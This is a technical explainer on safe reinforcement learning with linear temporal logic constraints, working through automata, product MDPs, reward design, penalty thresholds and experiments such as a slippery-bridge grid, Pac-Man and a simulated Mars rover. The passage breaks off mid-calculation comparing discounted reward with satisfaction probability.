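# Safe reinforcement learning with temporal-logic constraints

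## What does it mean to give a learning agent a safety rule in temporal logic?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program improves its behaviour by acting, observing what follows and collecting numerical rewards. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 as a language for checking computer programs. Its formulas describe properties of a system's whole run, such as that something never happens, that something eventually happens, or that one thing holds until another does. In safe reinforcement learning with temporal-logic constraints, a designer writes the task, the safety rule or both as LTL formulas, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that satisfies them.

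The usual alternative is to express every requirement through rewards. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2019), in *Towards Verifiable and Safe Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this works poorly for long or safety-critical tasks, because turning a goal with several stages into rewards by hand is cumbersome and sometimes impossible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a violation may be rare but catastrophic, and may be unacceptable even during learning. A formula states the requirement directly. The agent still learns from rewards, so most methods translate the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks progress on the formula, and derive rewards from the automaton.

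### A robot, a slippery grid and a bridge

In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) use an example small enough to follow by hand. A robot starts in the bottom left of a 20 by 20 grid and must reach a target by crossing a bridge with unsafe cells around it. In every cell, the robot can choose left, right, up, down or stay. Because the grid is slippery, the robot ends up where its action should take it with probability 85%, and lands in a random cell of its neighbourhood, which includes its current cell, with probability 15%. The robot does not know these probabilities in advance.

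The standard model for this situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here the 400 cells), a set of actions (here five), a starting state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

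To compare policies one needs a score. The usual one is the expected discounted return,

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards that the agent collects when it starts in s and follows π, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In the bridge example γ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 that is 20 steps away counts for 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. An optimal policy has the highest return from every state.

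With known transition probabilities, a computer could calculate that policy outright. The robot lacks them, and so it learns by trial. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action: the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + μ [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

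where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′ and the step size μ sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose that all estimates start at zero, that reaching the target pays 1 and ends the episode, and that μ is 0.85, as in the bridge experiment. The first arrival raises the estimate for the last move to 0.85. When the robot next makes the move before that one, it earns nothing, but the maximum now finds 0.85 in the cell ahead, and the estimate rises to 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.85, about 0.65. Value spreads backwards from the target in this way, and at no point does the robot estimate the transition probabilities. That makes Q-learning model-free.

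The maximum also lets Q-learning learn about the optimal policy while the robot follows another, because the update uses the best action in s′ whatever the robot does there next. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, call this off-policy learning. It is convenient for a safety method because a separate component can overrule the robot's choices during training without changing which policy the estimates describe. However, according to the textbook's section on *Q-learning*, the proof of convergence requires the agent to keep updating every state-action pair, which on this grid includes the steps off the bridge.

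### From cells to formulas

A formula can refer to cell (7, 12) only through basic propositions such as "target" and "unsafe". A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. An ordinary cell has the empty label, and a cell beside the bridge has the label {unsafe}. As the robot moves, it produces a sequence of labels, and LTL formulas are true or false of such sequences. In *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a set of test environments for this kind of learning, the labelling function checks a robot's position against coloured regions or, for a robot arm, reads contact information.

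LTL adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". For an infinite sequence of labels and formulas φ and ψ:

- A proposition holds at step i if it belongs to the label of step i.
- `X φ` (next) holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- `φ U ψ` (until) holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j, now or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to j − 1.
- `F φ` (eventually) is short for `true U φ`, so φ holds now or at some later step.
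- `G φ` (always) is short for `not F not φ`, so φ holds now and at every later step.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. With a little practice one can read these formulas aloud.

| Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| `F target and G not unsafe` | Reach the target at some point, and never enter an unsafe cell. |
| `(not unsafe) U target` | Stay off unsafe cells until you reach the target, and do reach it. |
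| `F (food1 and F food2)` | Get to the first food and, from there, to the second. |
| `G (not blue or F green)` | Every visit to blue leads to green sooner or later. |
| `F G yellow` | Get to yellow and, from some moment on, never leave it. |
| `G F blue and G F green and G not (yellow or magenta)` | Keep returning to blue and to green for ever, and never touch yellow or magenta. |

The top row is the bridge task. The row below it looks similar but permits the robot to enter an unsafe cell after it has reached the target. The food formula is part of a Pac-Man task from Hasanbeig and colleagues, and the patrol in the last row is one of Guo and colleagues' test specifications. The order of operators matters. `G F blue` requires the robot to visit blue infinitely often, while `F G blue` requires it to eventually stay there forever.

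Because formulas refer to infinite runs, the bridge example needs a convention for what happens after the robot reaches the target. If the robot kept moving on the slippery grid, a series of slips would eventually put it in an unsafe cell with probability 1, and every policy would fail. The task makes sense if the target ends the run. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a program that stops as an infinite run that repeats the final state forever.

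Two logics related to LTL handle time differently. Finite-trace LTL uses much the same operators but evaluates them on runs that end, so `G not unsafe` means "not unsafe up to the last step". It suits tasks with a natural finish, but not endless ones such as continuous patrols. Signal temporal logic describes real-valued signals, such as a distance or a speed, and puts explicit time bounds on its operators. It can also measure by how much a run meets or misses a requirement, and that margin can serve as a reward. Researchers have combined this logic with Q-learning since at least 2016, as the references in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) show.

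### Safety, liveness and the chance of success

The two halves of `F target and G not unsafe` fail in different ways. If the robot enters an unsafe cell at step 12, `G not unsafe` becomes false, and nothing the robot does afterwards can make it true. Alpern and Schneider define a safety property as one where every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property.

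The formula `G F charge` requires a robot to return to its charger again and again. A million steps without a single charge do not violate it, because the robot might charge at the next step and regularly from then on. This makes it a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. `F target` is also a liveness property, but adding a deadline, as in "reach the target within 50 steps", makes it a safety property because a violation can be detected after 50 steps.

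Many useful formulas combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider split "until" into a safety part (nothing forbidden happens before the goal) and a liveness part (the goal is eventually reached), and they prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A safety violation happens at an identifiable moment, so a component that watches the run may be able to act just before it. Shields, which block or replace unsafe actions, depend on this. Liveness violations have no comparable moment. In an MDP, however, a robot that falls into a pit with no exit can no longer satisfy `F target`, even though the logic alone still permits a continuation that reaches the target.

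On a slippery grid, the same policy can produce different runs. The satisfaction probability of a formula φ under a policy π, written Pr(π ⊨ φ), is the probability that a run produced by π satisfies φ. Suppose a bridge is one cell wide and three cells long, and a slip is equally likely to leave the robot in its own cell or move it to any of the four adjacent cells. Two of these five cells are unsafe, so with a slip probability of 0.15, each step on the bridge carries a risk of 0.15 × 2/5, or 6%. The probability of taking three such steps safely is about 0.94³, or 83%. The true probability of crossing safely is slightly lower because some slips delay the robot on the bridge. If the bridge is the only way across, no policy can do better, however long the robot trains.

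### Why a penalty is not a rule

The obvious way to keep a robot off unsafe cells without any logic is to subtract points when it enters one. Whether this works depends on the map. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at the target and, for simplicity, no slipping, a safe route of 20 steps has a value of 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. A 10-step shortcut that crosses one unsafe cell at step 5, incurring a penalty c, has a value of 0.9¹⁰ − 0.9⁵c ≈ 0.35 − 0.59c. At c = 0.3 this is about 0.17, so a robot following the optimal policy crosses the unsafe cell every time.

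Raising the penalty c to 0.5 makes the safe route the better choice on this map, since the shortcut is then worth only 0.05. But if the safe route were 40 steps long, it would be worth less than 0.02, and the shortcut would again be the better choice at the same penalty. `G not unsafe` rules out the shortcut on both maps.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a still smaller example. Every ordinary step carries a penalty of 1. From the start, one action leads directly to an unsafe end state, and the other leads to the goal in two steps. If entering the unsafe state also carries a penalty of 1, the optimal policy always enters it, because the total penalty is 1 instead of 2. The route to the goal becomes the better choice only when the penalty for the unsafe state is above 2.

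Their paper also contains the best defence of penalties. For undiscounted tasks that end in a goal or an unsafe state, it derives a penalty threshold beyond which every optimal policy has the lowest achievable probability of ending up unsafe. Unless the lowest ordinary reward is already lower, the threshold is (R_min − R_max) × D/C, where R_min and R_max bound the rewards, D is the longest expected time to reach an end state, and C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. In the small case this gives (−1 − 0) × 2/1 = −2, exactly the turning point. So a sufficient penalty can exist, but its size depends on D and C, which a designer seldom knows before training. Choosing an enormous penalty to be sure can slow learning, as it did in a grid experiment by Nangue Tasse and colleagues.

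### Limits on cost and limits on probability

A more disciplined approach separates the reward from the safety requirement. In a constrained MDP, the agent earns a reward and incurs a cost, for instance 1 for every step in an unsafe cell. It must maximise expected return while keeping the expected total cost below a limit ξ. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this as one of the most popular formulations, partly because cost has the same mathematical form as reward and existing algorithms can be reused.

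An expected cost is an average, though, so policies that behave quite differently can have the same expected cost. One policy might enter the unsafe area in 1 episode out of 100 and stay for 50 steps, while another enters it for a single step in every second episode. Both have an expected cost of 0.5, but the probability of a violation is 1% for the first and 50% for the second.

The alternative is to limit that probability itself: the chance that the agent is ever in an unsafe state during an episode must not exceed ξ. In LTL terms this is a limit on the chance of violating `G not unsafe` over the length of the episode. Wachi and colleagues note that such a constraint is hard to handle directly, and that researchers often replace it with a stricter one by means of the inequality

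P(ever unsafe) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability of a violation below 1%. The reverse does not hold, as the policy with the rare 50-step stays shows, so a learner that relies on the inequality may reject acceptable policies. Discounting adds a further gap between expected cost and violation probability, because later violations count for less. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quantifies this effect for episodes with a last step T and an allowed violation probability δ. With a suitable cost function, meeting the limit on cost guarantees meeting the limit on probability without error if γ = 1, and otherwise up to an error of order δT(1 − γ).

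Even when a rule only limits total damage, requiring the limit to hold with probability one is different from requiring it to hold on average. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage each time it goes left. Under a hard limit of 5 units, the optimal policy goes left five times and stops. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step, so one episode in six ends with no damage and about 13% end with more than 10 units.

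LTL methods often put the whole formula into the objective and maximise the probability of satisfying it, as Hasanbeig and colleagues do. This does not limit the probability of a violation. On the narrow bridge, a robot that crosses satisfies `F target and G not unsafe` in about 82% of runs and enters an unsafe cell in the rest. A robot that keeps well away from the bridge practically never violates the safety half in an episode of ordinary length, but it never satisfies the whole formula, so maximisation favours crossing. A designer who can accept a violation in at most one run in six has to add a separate limit on the probability of violating `G not unsafe`.

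### Three promises about training

All of this concerns a single fixed policy, but a learner goes through thousands of policies before it settles on one. "Safe reinforcement learning" can therefore mean that the final policy is safe, that every training episode is safe, or that violations during training are rare. Papers often conflate these meanings.

A cliff-walking example in Sutton and Barto's section on *Q-learning* shows that an agent can learn a safe path and still be unsafe during training. The agent loses 1 point per step and 100 points for stepping off a cliff, and it takes a random action one time in ten. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right along the edge. An agent that followed this path exactly would never fall, but this one keeps falling because it keeps exploring. A related algorithm, Sarsa, updates its estimates with the action that the agent actually takes next, so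 the estimates include the risk of exploring, and it learns a longer path away from the edge. According to Hasanbeig and colleagues, most work on safe reinforcement learning reduces the risk that the trained agent violates its specification but does not ensure safety during exploration.

The demand that every training episode be safe is much stronger. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states it as constraints that must hold with probability 1 even during training, and gives planetary exploration and healthcare as intended uses. This is achievable in some settings. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter with a strict guarantee allowed no violations on two simulated tasks over five random seeds. The result depended on the filter, since a second one that relied on a neural network's approximation let some violations through.

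Some safety guarantees allow a limited amount of violation during training. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that may behave unsafely while it gathers its first estimates, but whose later policies, with high probability, all satisfy the constraints. If they do, and the early phase lasts t episodes that each violate the constraints by at most d, the total violation is at most d × t, however long training continues. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but even one unsafe episode can be too many when there is only one expensive robot.

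*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "safety during learning" to mean that, with high probability, every policy the agent executes keeps its expected cost below the limit. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because an individual run may still exceed the limit, as the paper notes.

No learner that attempts to cross the slippery bridge can meet the strictest guarantee, that every episode is safe, because each crossing carries some chance of slipping into an unsafe cell. A robot that stays away from the bridge might keep every episode safe, but it would never reach the target. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore require their learner to avoid violations during training "up to some probability level".

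## How does a formula become a signal that an agent can learn from?

In the Pac-Man task `F (food1 and F food2)`, moving to the second food completes the task if Pac-Man has already been to the first, and achieves nothing if he has not. His position is the same in both cases, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action is also the same, and it is wrong in one of them. The correct turn at a junction also depends on where Pac-Man has been, so his current position is not enough to choose a move.

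An automaton summarizes the part of the agent's history that matters for the task and updates the summary at every step. Here, until the task is complete, the summary only needs to record whether Pac-Man has been to the first food. The whole history would not work as a state because it grows with every step, so the agent would never be in the same state twice and could not improve its estimates by revisiting states.

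### A three-state automaton for the bridge

An automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a transition rule that gives the next state from the current state and the label it reads. An infinite sequence of labels produces an infinite run through these states. Because there are finitely many states, the run must visit at least one of them infinitely often. A Büchi automaton also has a set of accepting states, and it accepts a run that visits at least one accepting state infinitely often.

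A generalised Büchi automaton has several accepting sets, F₁ to F_f, and a run must visit each set infinitely often. If inf(θ) stands for the states that occur infinitely often in the run θ, the condition is

inf(θ) ∩ F_j ≠ ∅ for every j from 1 to f.

This suits patrols, which can have one accepting set for each place on the route. The bridge task, `F target and G not unsafe`, needs only one accepting set, {q₁}, and three states:

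| State | Meaning | After an empty label | After {target} | After {unsafe} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | On the way, no violation | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ |
| q₁ | Target reached, no violation | q₁ | q₁ | q₂ |
| q₂ | Violation | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

In two short runs, the first robot crosses the bridge without falling, and the second slips off, climbs back and reaches the target one step later.

| Step | First robot's label | Automaton | Second robot's label | Automaton |
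|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | q₀ | empty | q₀ |
| 1 | empty | q₀ | empty | q₀ |
| 2 | empty | q₀ | {unsafe} | q₂ |
| 3 | {target} | q₁ | empty | q₂ |
| 4 | {target} | q₁ | {target} | q₂ |

At step 4 both robots stand on the target. The run ends there, and by convention the final state repeats for ever, so the first robot's automaton stays in q₁ and accepts. The second robot's automaton is in q₂ and can never leave it.

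### Why some formulas need a guess

The bridge automaton is deterministic, meaning that from any state, each label leads to exactly one next state. No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy `F G yellow`, which requires the robot to eventually stay on yellow forever. If one did, it would have to reach an accepting state after finitely many yellow labels, because a run of only yellow satisfies the formula. If one blue label came next and every label after it were yellow, the formula would still hold, so the automaton would have to reach an accepting state again. Now consider a run that adds another blue label after each such visit. The automaton accepts this run because it visits accepting states infinitely often, but the run violates the formula because the robot leaves yellow infinitely often.

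The solution is to use a nondeterministic automaton. It can stay in q₀ whatever the labels are, or jump at any time to an accepting state q₁, where the first label without yellow sends it to a dead end. It accepts a run if at least one choice of jump time lets it stay in q₁ forever. This causes no problem for a finished recording, since a checker can try every jump time. But a robot must choose when the automaton jumps before it knows the later labels, and on slippery ground those labels depend partly on chance.

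A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) limits nondeterministic choice. Its states are divided into an initial part and an accepting part. The accepting part contains all the accepting states, is deterministic, and cannot be left once entered. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) uses LDBAs whose initial part is also deterministic. The only choices left are epsilon-transitions from the initial part into the accepting part, which change the automaton's state without reading a label.

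The learner treats each possible jump as an extra action. A robot with the formula `F G yellow` can go left, right, up or down, stay, or jump. The jump leaves it in its cell and moves the automaton from q₀ to q₁ with probability 1. The jump succeeds if the robot first finds a yellow cell where it can remain, but if it jumps too early, the run fails at the next label without yellow. The policy now includes when to jump, and the robot learns this as it learns any other move.

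Hasanbeig and colleagues warn that not every LDBA is suitable for this. For example, an automaton might offer two jumps before a coin toss, one that leads to acceptance after heads and one that leads to acceptance after tails. For each outcome, one of the jumps works, so the automaton accepts every sequence. But the agent must choose a jump before the toss, so it succeeds only half the time even though the formula holds with probability 1. The translation from LTL must rule out such guesses about chance events.

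### The product that nobody builds

Pairing the environment with the automaton gives the product MDP. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is the robot's cell and q the automaton's state. When the robot takes action a, the environment picks the next cell s′ with its usual probability, and the automaton reads the new label:

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ is the state that the automaton enters from q on reading L(s′), and 0 otherwise.

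On the narrow bridge, a slip takes the robot to a particular unsafe neighbour with probability 0.15/5 = 0.03, so the product moves from q₀ to q₂ through that neighbour with the same probability. This definition pairs the starting cell with q₀ and uses only the labels of cells that the robot enters later, so a label on the starting cell would have no effect. This does not affect the bridge example, where the starting cell has no label.

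The 20 by 20 grid has 400 cells, so its product has 1,200 pairs. The next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, which is the Markov assumption that Q-learning needs. The same cell can have different values and different best actions depending on q. The resulting policy is a finite-memory policy on the original grid.

The agent never has to construct this product. A computer can translate the formula into the automaton before training, without any knowledge of the environment. During training, the agent stores the automaton's current state, reads one label per step, and looks up the next state. Its Q-table needs entries only for the pairs it encounters, so the method can stay model-free. However, the method depends on accurate labels, so the robot must correctly detect when a cell is unsafe.

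### Paying for progress

The reward should make the agent visit every accepting set again and again. A fixed payment for each accepting state would not achieve this. A patrol robot that must satisfy `G F blue and G F green` could stay on blue and collect its payment at every step. In *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018) avoid this with a list of the accepting sets that the agent has still to visit, which they call the accepting frontier. The rule has four steps:

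1. At the start, put all the accepting sets F₁ to F_f on the list.
2. After each action, pay a positive reward r_p if the automaton's new state belongs to a set on the list. Otherwise pay r_n, which is zero or close to it.
3. Remove the set that the agent has just visited.
4. If it was the last one on the list, refill the list with all the other sets.

For a patrol between blue and green, the payments come out as follows.

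| Step | Label | Still to visit | Reward | Still to visit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {blue} | blue, green | r_p | green |
| 2 | {blue} | green | 0 | green |
| 3 | empty | green | 0 | green |
| 4 | {green} | green | r_p | blue |
| 5 | {green} | blue | 0 | blue |
| 6 | {blue} | blue | r_p | green |

Staying put earns nothing after the first visit, and only going back and forth keeps the payments coming.

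The rule as printed needs a correction for formulas with a single accepting set. For these formulas, "all the other sets" is an empty list, so the agent would receive one reward and never another. The papers' proofs assume that an agent that keeps satisfying the formula keeps receiving rewards, and the explanation in the 2019 paper exempts the last remaining set from removal. The rule is therefore best read as leaving a lone set on the list permanently. The correction makes no difference on the bridge, where the run ends at the target, but without it, a robot following `F G yellow` would have no reason to stay on yellow after its only reward.

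The list is also a form of memory, and Q-learning works on pairs (s, q) only if the pair determines the reward. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that in their automata the list depends only on the automaton's current state. This is not true of every automaton. Suppose a patrol automaton's states record only whether the robot is on blue, on green or elsewhere. In a corridor between the two places the state is always "elsewhere", yet the robot should head for green if it last visited blue and for blue if it last visited green. With an automaton like this, the agent has to store the list as part of its state.

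### Dead ends

The state q₂ in the bridge automaton is a sink: the automaton cannot leave it and cannot accept from it. Once the automaton enters a sink, the formula is false whatever happens next, so the algorithm ends the training episode and starts a new one. (The formal definition in both papers omits the condition that there is no way out, although the text around it includes it. Taken literally, it would make q₀ a sink and end every episode before the first move.)

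A robot that enters an unsafe cell receives no penalty, but it loses every reward it could still have earned. This solves the shortcut problem, which penalties could not. If the robot never slips, taking the shortcut now brings it to the target with the automaton in q₂, and it earns 0. The safe route is worth more than 0 however long it is, so the robot takes it on either map and nobody has to tune a penalty. On slippery ground the comparison is harder, because the quicker route is only more likely to fail than the slower one, not certain to fail.

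A sink in the automaton differs from a trap in the environment, such as a pit with no exit. When the robot falls into the pit, the automaton remains in q₀ because no label has shown a violation. The algorithm then runs the episode to its step limit. It learns to avoid the pit only because it never receives a reward there.

### From rewards to satisfaction

Hasanbeig and colleagues explain why maximising this reward should lead an agent to satisfy the formula. When the agent follows a fixed policy on a finite product, every run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that group infinitely often. If the group includes a state from every accepting set, the run satisfies the formula and the agent keeps receiving rewards forever. If the group misses even one set, that set stays on the list, the list never refills, and the agent receives only finitely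 many rewards. Over a long enough horizon, runs that satisfy the formula therefore collect more reward.

From this they conclude that Q-learning, in the limit, finds a policy that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability. The argument relies on a suitable discount factor, without which the policy that collects the most reward can differ from the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Hasanbeig's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020), also makes the guarantee conditional on stated assumptions. A weaker theorem in the 2018 and 2019 papers guarantees a policy that "satisfies" the formula if one exists, but "satisfies" there means only that the satisfaction probability is above zero, so a robot that crosses the bridge safely one time in a thousand would meet the definition.

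The papers also claim to find a "closest" policy when no policy can satisfy the formula. They measure closeness by the number of different accepting sets the agent visits. This is reasonable for a patrol, because the robot still goes to blue if a wall cuts off green. It doesn't help with `F target and G not unsafe`, which has only one accepting set. If the target is unreachable, a robot that waits in a safe corner and a robot that walks into an unsafe cell count as equally close.

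While it learns, the algorithm can also calculate how likely the formula is to hold. It counts how often each action led from one cell to another, turns the counts into estimated probabilities P̄, and repeatedly updates

p(s, q) ← max over a of Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) p(s′, q′),

where the sum runs over the possible next cells. The estimate p starts at 0 in the sinks and at 1 everywhere else. This part does estimate the transition probabilities, so only the search for a policy is model-free. The starting values have a further consequence, since nothing except a sink ever pulls an estimate below 1. If a robot could wait for ever in a cell without slipping, its estimate there would remain at 1 although it never reached the target. In a grid that is slippery everywhere this does not arise, because a robot that waits long enough slides into an unsafe cell with probability 1.

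### How the field got here

Earlier learning methods for LTL avoided guesses by using deterministic Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has pairs of state sets (G_i, B_i) and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits G_i infinitely often and B_i only finitely often. For `F G yellow`, two states suffice. The automaton is in Y after a yellow label and in N after any other label. With G = {Y} and B = {N}, it accepts a run exactly when the visits to N eventually stop. Deterministic Rabin automata need no jumps, but they can be very large, and the reward has to reflect two opposite conditions for every pair.

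According to Hasanbeig and colleagues, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues took this route in 2014. Their method estimates the transition probabilities and assigns a separate reward for each Rabin pair. Its proof covers only policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1, and no such policy exists on the slippery bridge. In the same year, Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu combined a Rabin automaton with an estimated model to compute policies with a PAC guarantee that their chance of success over a fixed number of steps is close to the best possible. Both descriptions come from proponents of a rival method, who had an interest in stressing what the older methods lacked.

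In 2016 Salomon Sickert and colleagues published a translation from LTL to LDBAs. It gave learners a single kind of condition to reward, visiting accepting states infinitely often, and it produced smaller automata for many formulas. Hasanbeig and colleagues built on it in 2018 and described their algorithm as the first model-free one for LTL. By 2019 Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues had developed another model-free method that used a different LDBA and a different reward.

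### What the first experiments found

The main test in the 2018 paper was a slippery grid of 40 by 40 cells, with two different layouts of unsafe areas and the same 85% chance of moving as intended as in the bridge example. One formula required the robot to reach the target. Another added an area that it had to visit first:

`F (pretarget and F target) and G (not target or G target) and G (not unsafe or G unsafe)`

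On its own, the last part would let the robot enter an unsafe cell, as long as it never left the unsafe area again. The full formula rules out any run that enters an unsafe cell, because the robot must eventually reach the target and stay there, and no cell is both target and unsafe.

The researchers show the learned routes after 200 episodes and 400,000 steps, with a step size and a discount factor of 0.9. In one layout, the route length took almost 400 episodes to settle. On a 3 by 3 grid with the formula `F G target`, which needs a jump, 20 episodes and 1,000 steps were enough. The calculated satisfaction probabilities matched those from PRISM, a model checker that is given the true transition probabilities. This comparison is a useful check of the arithmetic, but it covered only one large layout and the 3 by 3 grid.

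The Pac-Man game was harder. Pac-Man had to visit two foods in either order and avoid four ghosts, each of which chased him with probability 0.9 and otherwise moved at random. In the 2018 paper, the learner found a stable winning policy after almost 20,000 episodes and needed about 25 steps to win. Hasanbeig and colleagues give 23 steps as human-level performance, but that figure is for ghosts that behave predictably. Ordinary Q-learning, with a reward only for winning, won a few times by luck but never reached a stable policy. The 2019 paper reports almost 80,000 episodes for a game with more than 80,000 states. Its formula also forbids Pac-Man from ever being caught, whereas the 2018 formula allows it once he has visited both foods.

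In the comparison with ordinary Q-learning, the agent with the automaton has two advantages, memory and a formula that spells out the winning sequence. Neither paper includes an ordinary learner that also receives a flag for the food already visited, which would show how much the memory alone contributes.

The often-repeated claim of a tenfold speed-up is based on a single small example from Sadigh and colleagues, in which a robot on a 5 by 5 grid has to patrol two areas forever and avoid a third. The Rabin automaton has six states, giving 150 product states, and the older algorithm needed 600 iterations. The LDBA has three states, giving 75 product states, and Hasanbeig and colleagues report the same trajectories after 50 iterations. The two studies also used different learning algorithms, so the 12-fold reduction can't be attributed to the smaller automaton alone.

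The most ambitious test was the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must fetch a key, return to a door and avoid a rolling skull. A player who moves at random almost never succeeds. DQN, the deep-learning system that had reached human level on a range of Atari games, scored zero on average. Hasanbeig and colleagues gave the formula to a Q-learner with more than 700,000 states. It opened the door after 10,000 episodes, which took a little over a day on a desktop computer.

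The researchers helped this agent considerably by extracting the positions of objects from the screen and cutting the 18 possible actions to the 6 that have any effect. They also described the skull's movement as a fixed cycle of positions and combined it with the automaton. To save time, the agent copied what it learned at one point of the cycle to all the others whenever this raised an estimate, so it initially rated a jump that had worked with the skull far away just as highly when the skull was close. DQN received raw pixels and the score. The result shows that a formula can lead an agent through a long sequence without intermediate rewards, but it does not show which of the two learning algorithms is better.

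All of these experiments used a table of Q-values, which cannot be built when positions are continuous. For continuous positions, Hasanbeig and colleagues train one small neural network for each automaton state, a version that none of the theorems covers. They start with the accepting states and work backwards so that value spreads towards the start. A single network with the automaton state as an input, which they tried first, performed poorly. They also add small random amounts to the rewards to keep the networks' weights from remaining identical.

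Experiments tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, using satellite images of two canyons as maps. The targets were dark seasonal streaks that may indicate water, and steep high ground was unsafe. The rover had to visit one group of streaks and then another in Melas Chasma, and reach a single target area in Coprates Chasma. The experiments compared the method with one that divides the map into cells as it explores, and with fitted value iteration, which computes values at fixed points.

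| Method | Melas: samples | Melas: success | Melas: training time | Coprates: samples | Coprates: success | Coprates: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 7,168 | 99% | 96 s | 2,680 | 98% | 166 s |
| Cells, 0.4 km resolution | 27,886 | 99% | 1,732 s | 8,040 | 98% | 3,666 s |
| Cells, 1.2 km resolution | 7,996 | 97% | 273 s | 3,140 | 96% | 931 s |
| Fitted value iteration | 40,000 | 98% | 4 s | 25,000 | 97% | 2 s |

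The success rates come from 100 test runs each, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little. The advantage in the number of samples is clearer. Fitted value iteration was by far the fastest, but it must be able to try any action from any chosen point as often as needed, which is possible in a simulator but not with a rover on Mars. The cell method failed every time with 2 km cells.

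### Reward machines

A designer can also skip the formula and write the automaton by hand, with rewards attached. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced this idea, called a reward machine, in 2018. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* defines a reward machine as a finite set of states U, a starting state u₀ and two functions. δ_u gives the next machine state from the current one and the propositions that are now true. δ_r assigns to each move between machine states a reward function, which may depend on the environment's state, the action and the next state. The agent learns on pairs (s, u), much as it does on the product MDP.

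A reward machine for the key and the door could give a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 1 for opening the door afterwards, and −0.01 for every step in between. An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so it cannot express that a quick success is better than a slow one, or that one target is worth three times as much as another. Reward machines can also count in cycles. A machine with two alternating states can reward the robot for having its light on at every even step and ignore the odd steps. Pierre Wolper proved in 1983 that no LTL formula can express this requirement.

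Conversely, LTL can express conditions on an infinite run that a sum of rewards may not capture. Take `F G yellow` and a machine that gives a reward of 1 for every yellow step. A robot that leaves yellow at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on violates the formula, because it never stops leaving. But it leaves less and less often, so its average reward per step approaches 1, the same as for a robot that stays on yellow forever. Discounting avoids this problem but creates another, because it gives almost no weight to the distant future, which determines whether `F G yellow` holds.

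Letting the designer choose the reward values also brings back the problem with penalties. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* runs several reward machines in parallel and takes a weighted sum of their rewards. If one machine handles the task and another handles safety, a large enough task reward can outweigh a violation, unless the designer makes the violation end all further reward, as a sink does.

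The two approaches coincide for many tasks. If a formula's automaton needs no jumps, it can be converted into a reward machine. The machine's state combines the automaton's state with the list of accepting sets still to visit, and the machine gives a reward of r_p when the agent visits a set on the list. A reward machine can include jumps only if the designer adds them to the agent's actions and gives each its own proposition, because the machine changes state only in response to propositions.

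## Does earning the most reward mean obeying the formula as often as possible?

With an ordinary discount factor, it does not. Suppose a robot has the formula `G F charge and G not unsafe` and receives a reward of 1 whenever its automaton enters an accepting state, which here happens each time it charges. Policy A walks to a distant charger that switches on every tenth step. It satisfies the formula with certainty and collects rewards at steps 20, 30, 40 and so on. Policy B makes for a charger beside a ledge. With probability 0.9 it arrives at step 1 and collects a reward at every step from then on. With probability 0.1 it falls off the ledge and never collects anything. For a discount factor of 0.9, the values are

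V_A = 0.9²⁰ + 0.9³⁰ + 0.9⁴⁰ + … = 0.9²⁰ / (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.19

V_B = 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

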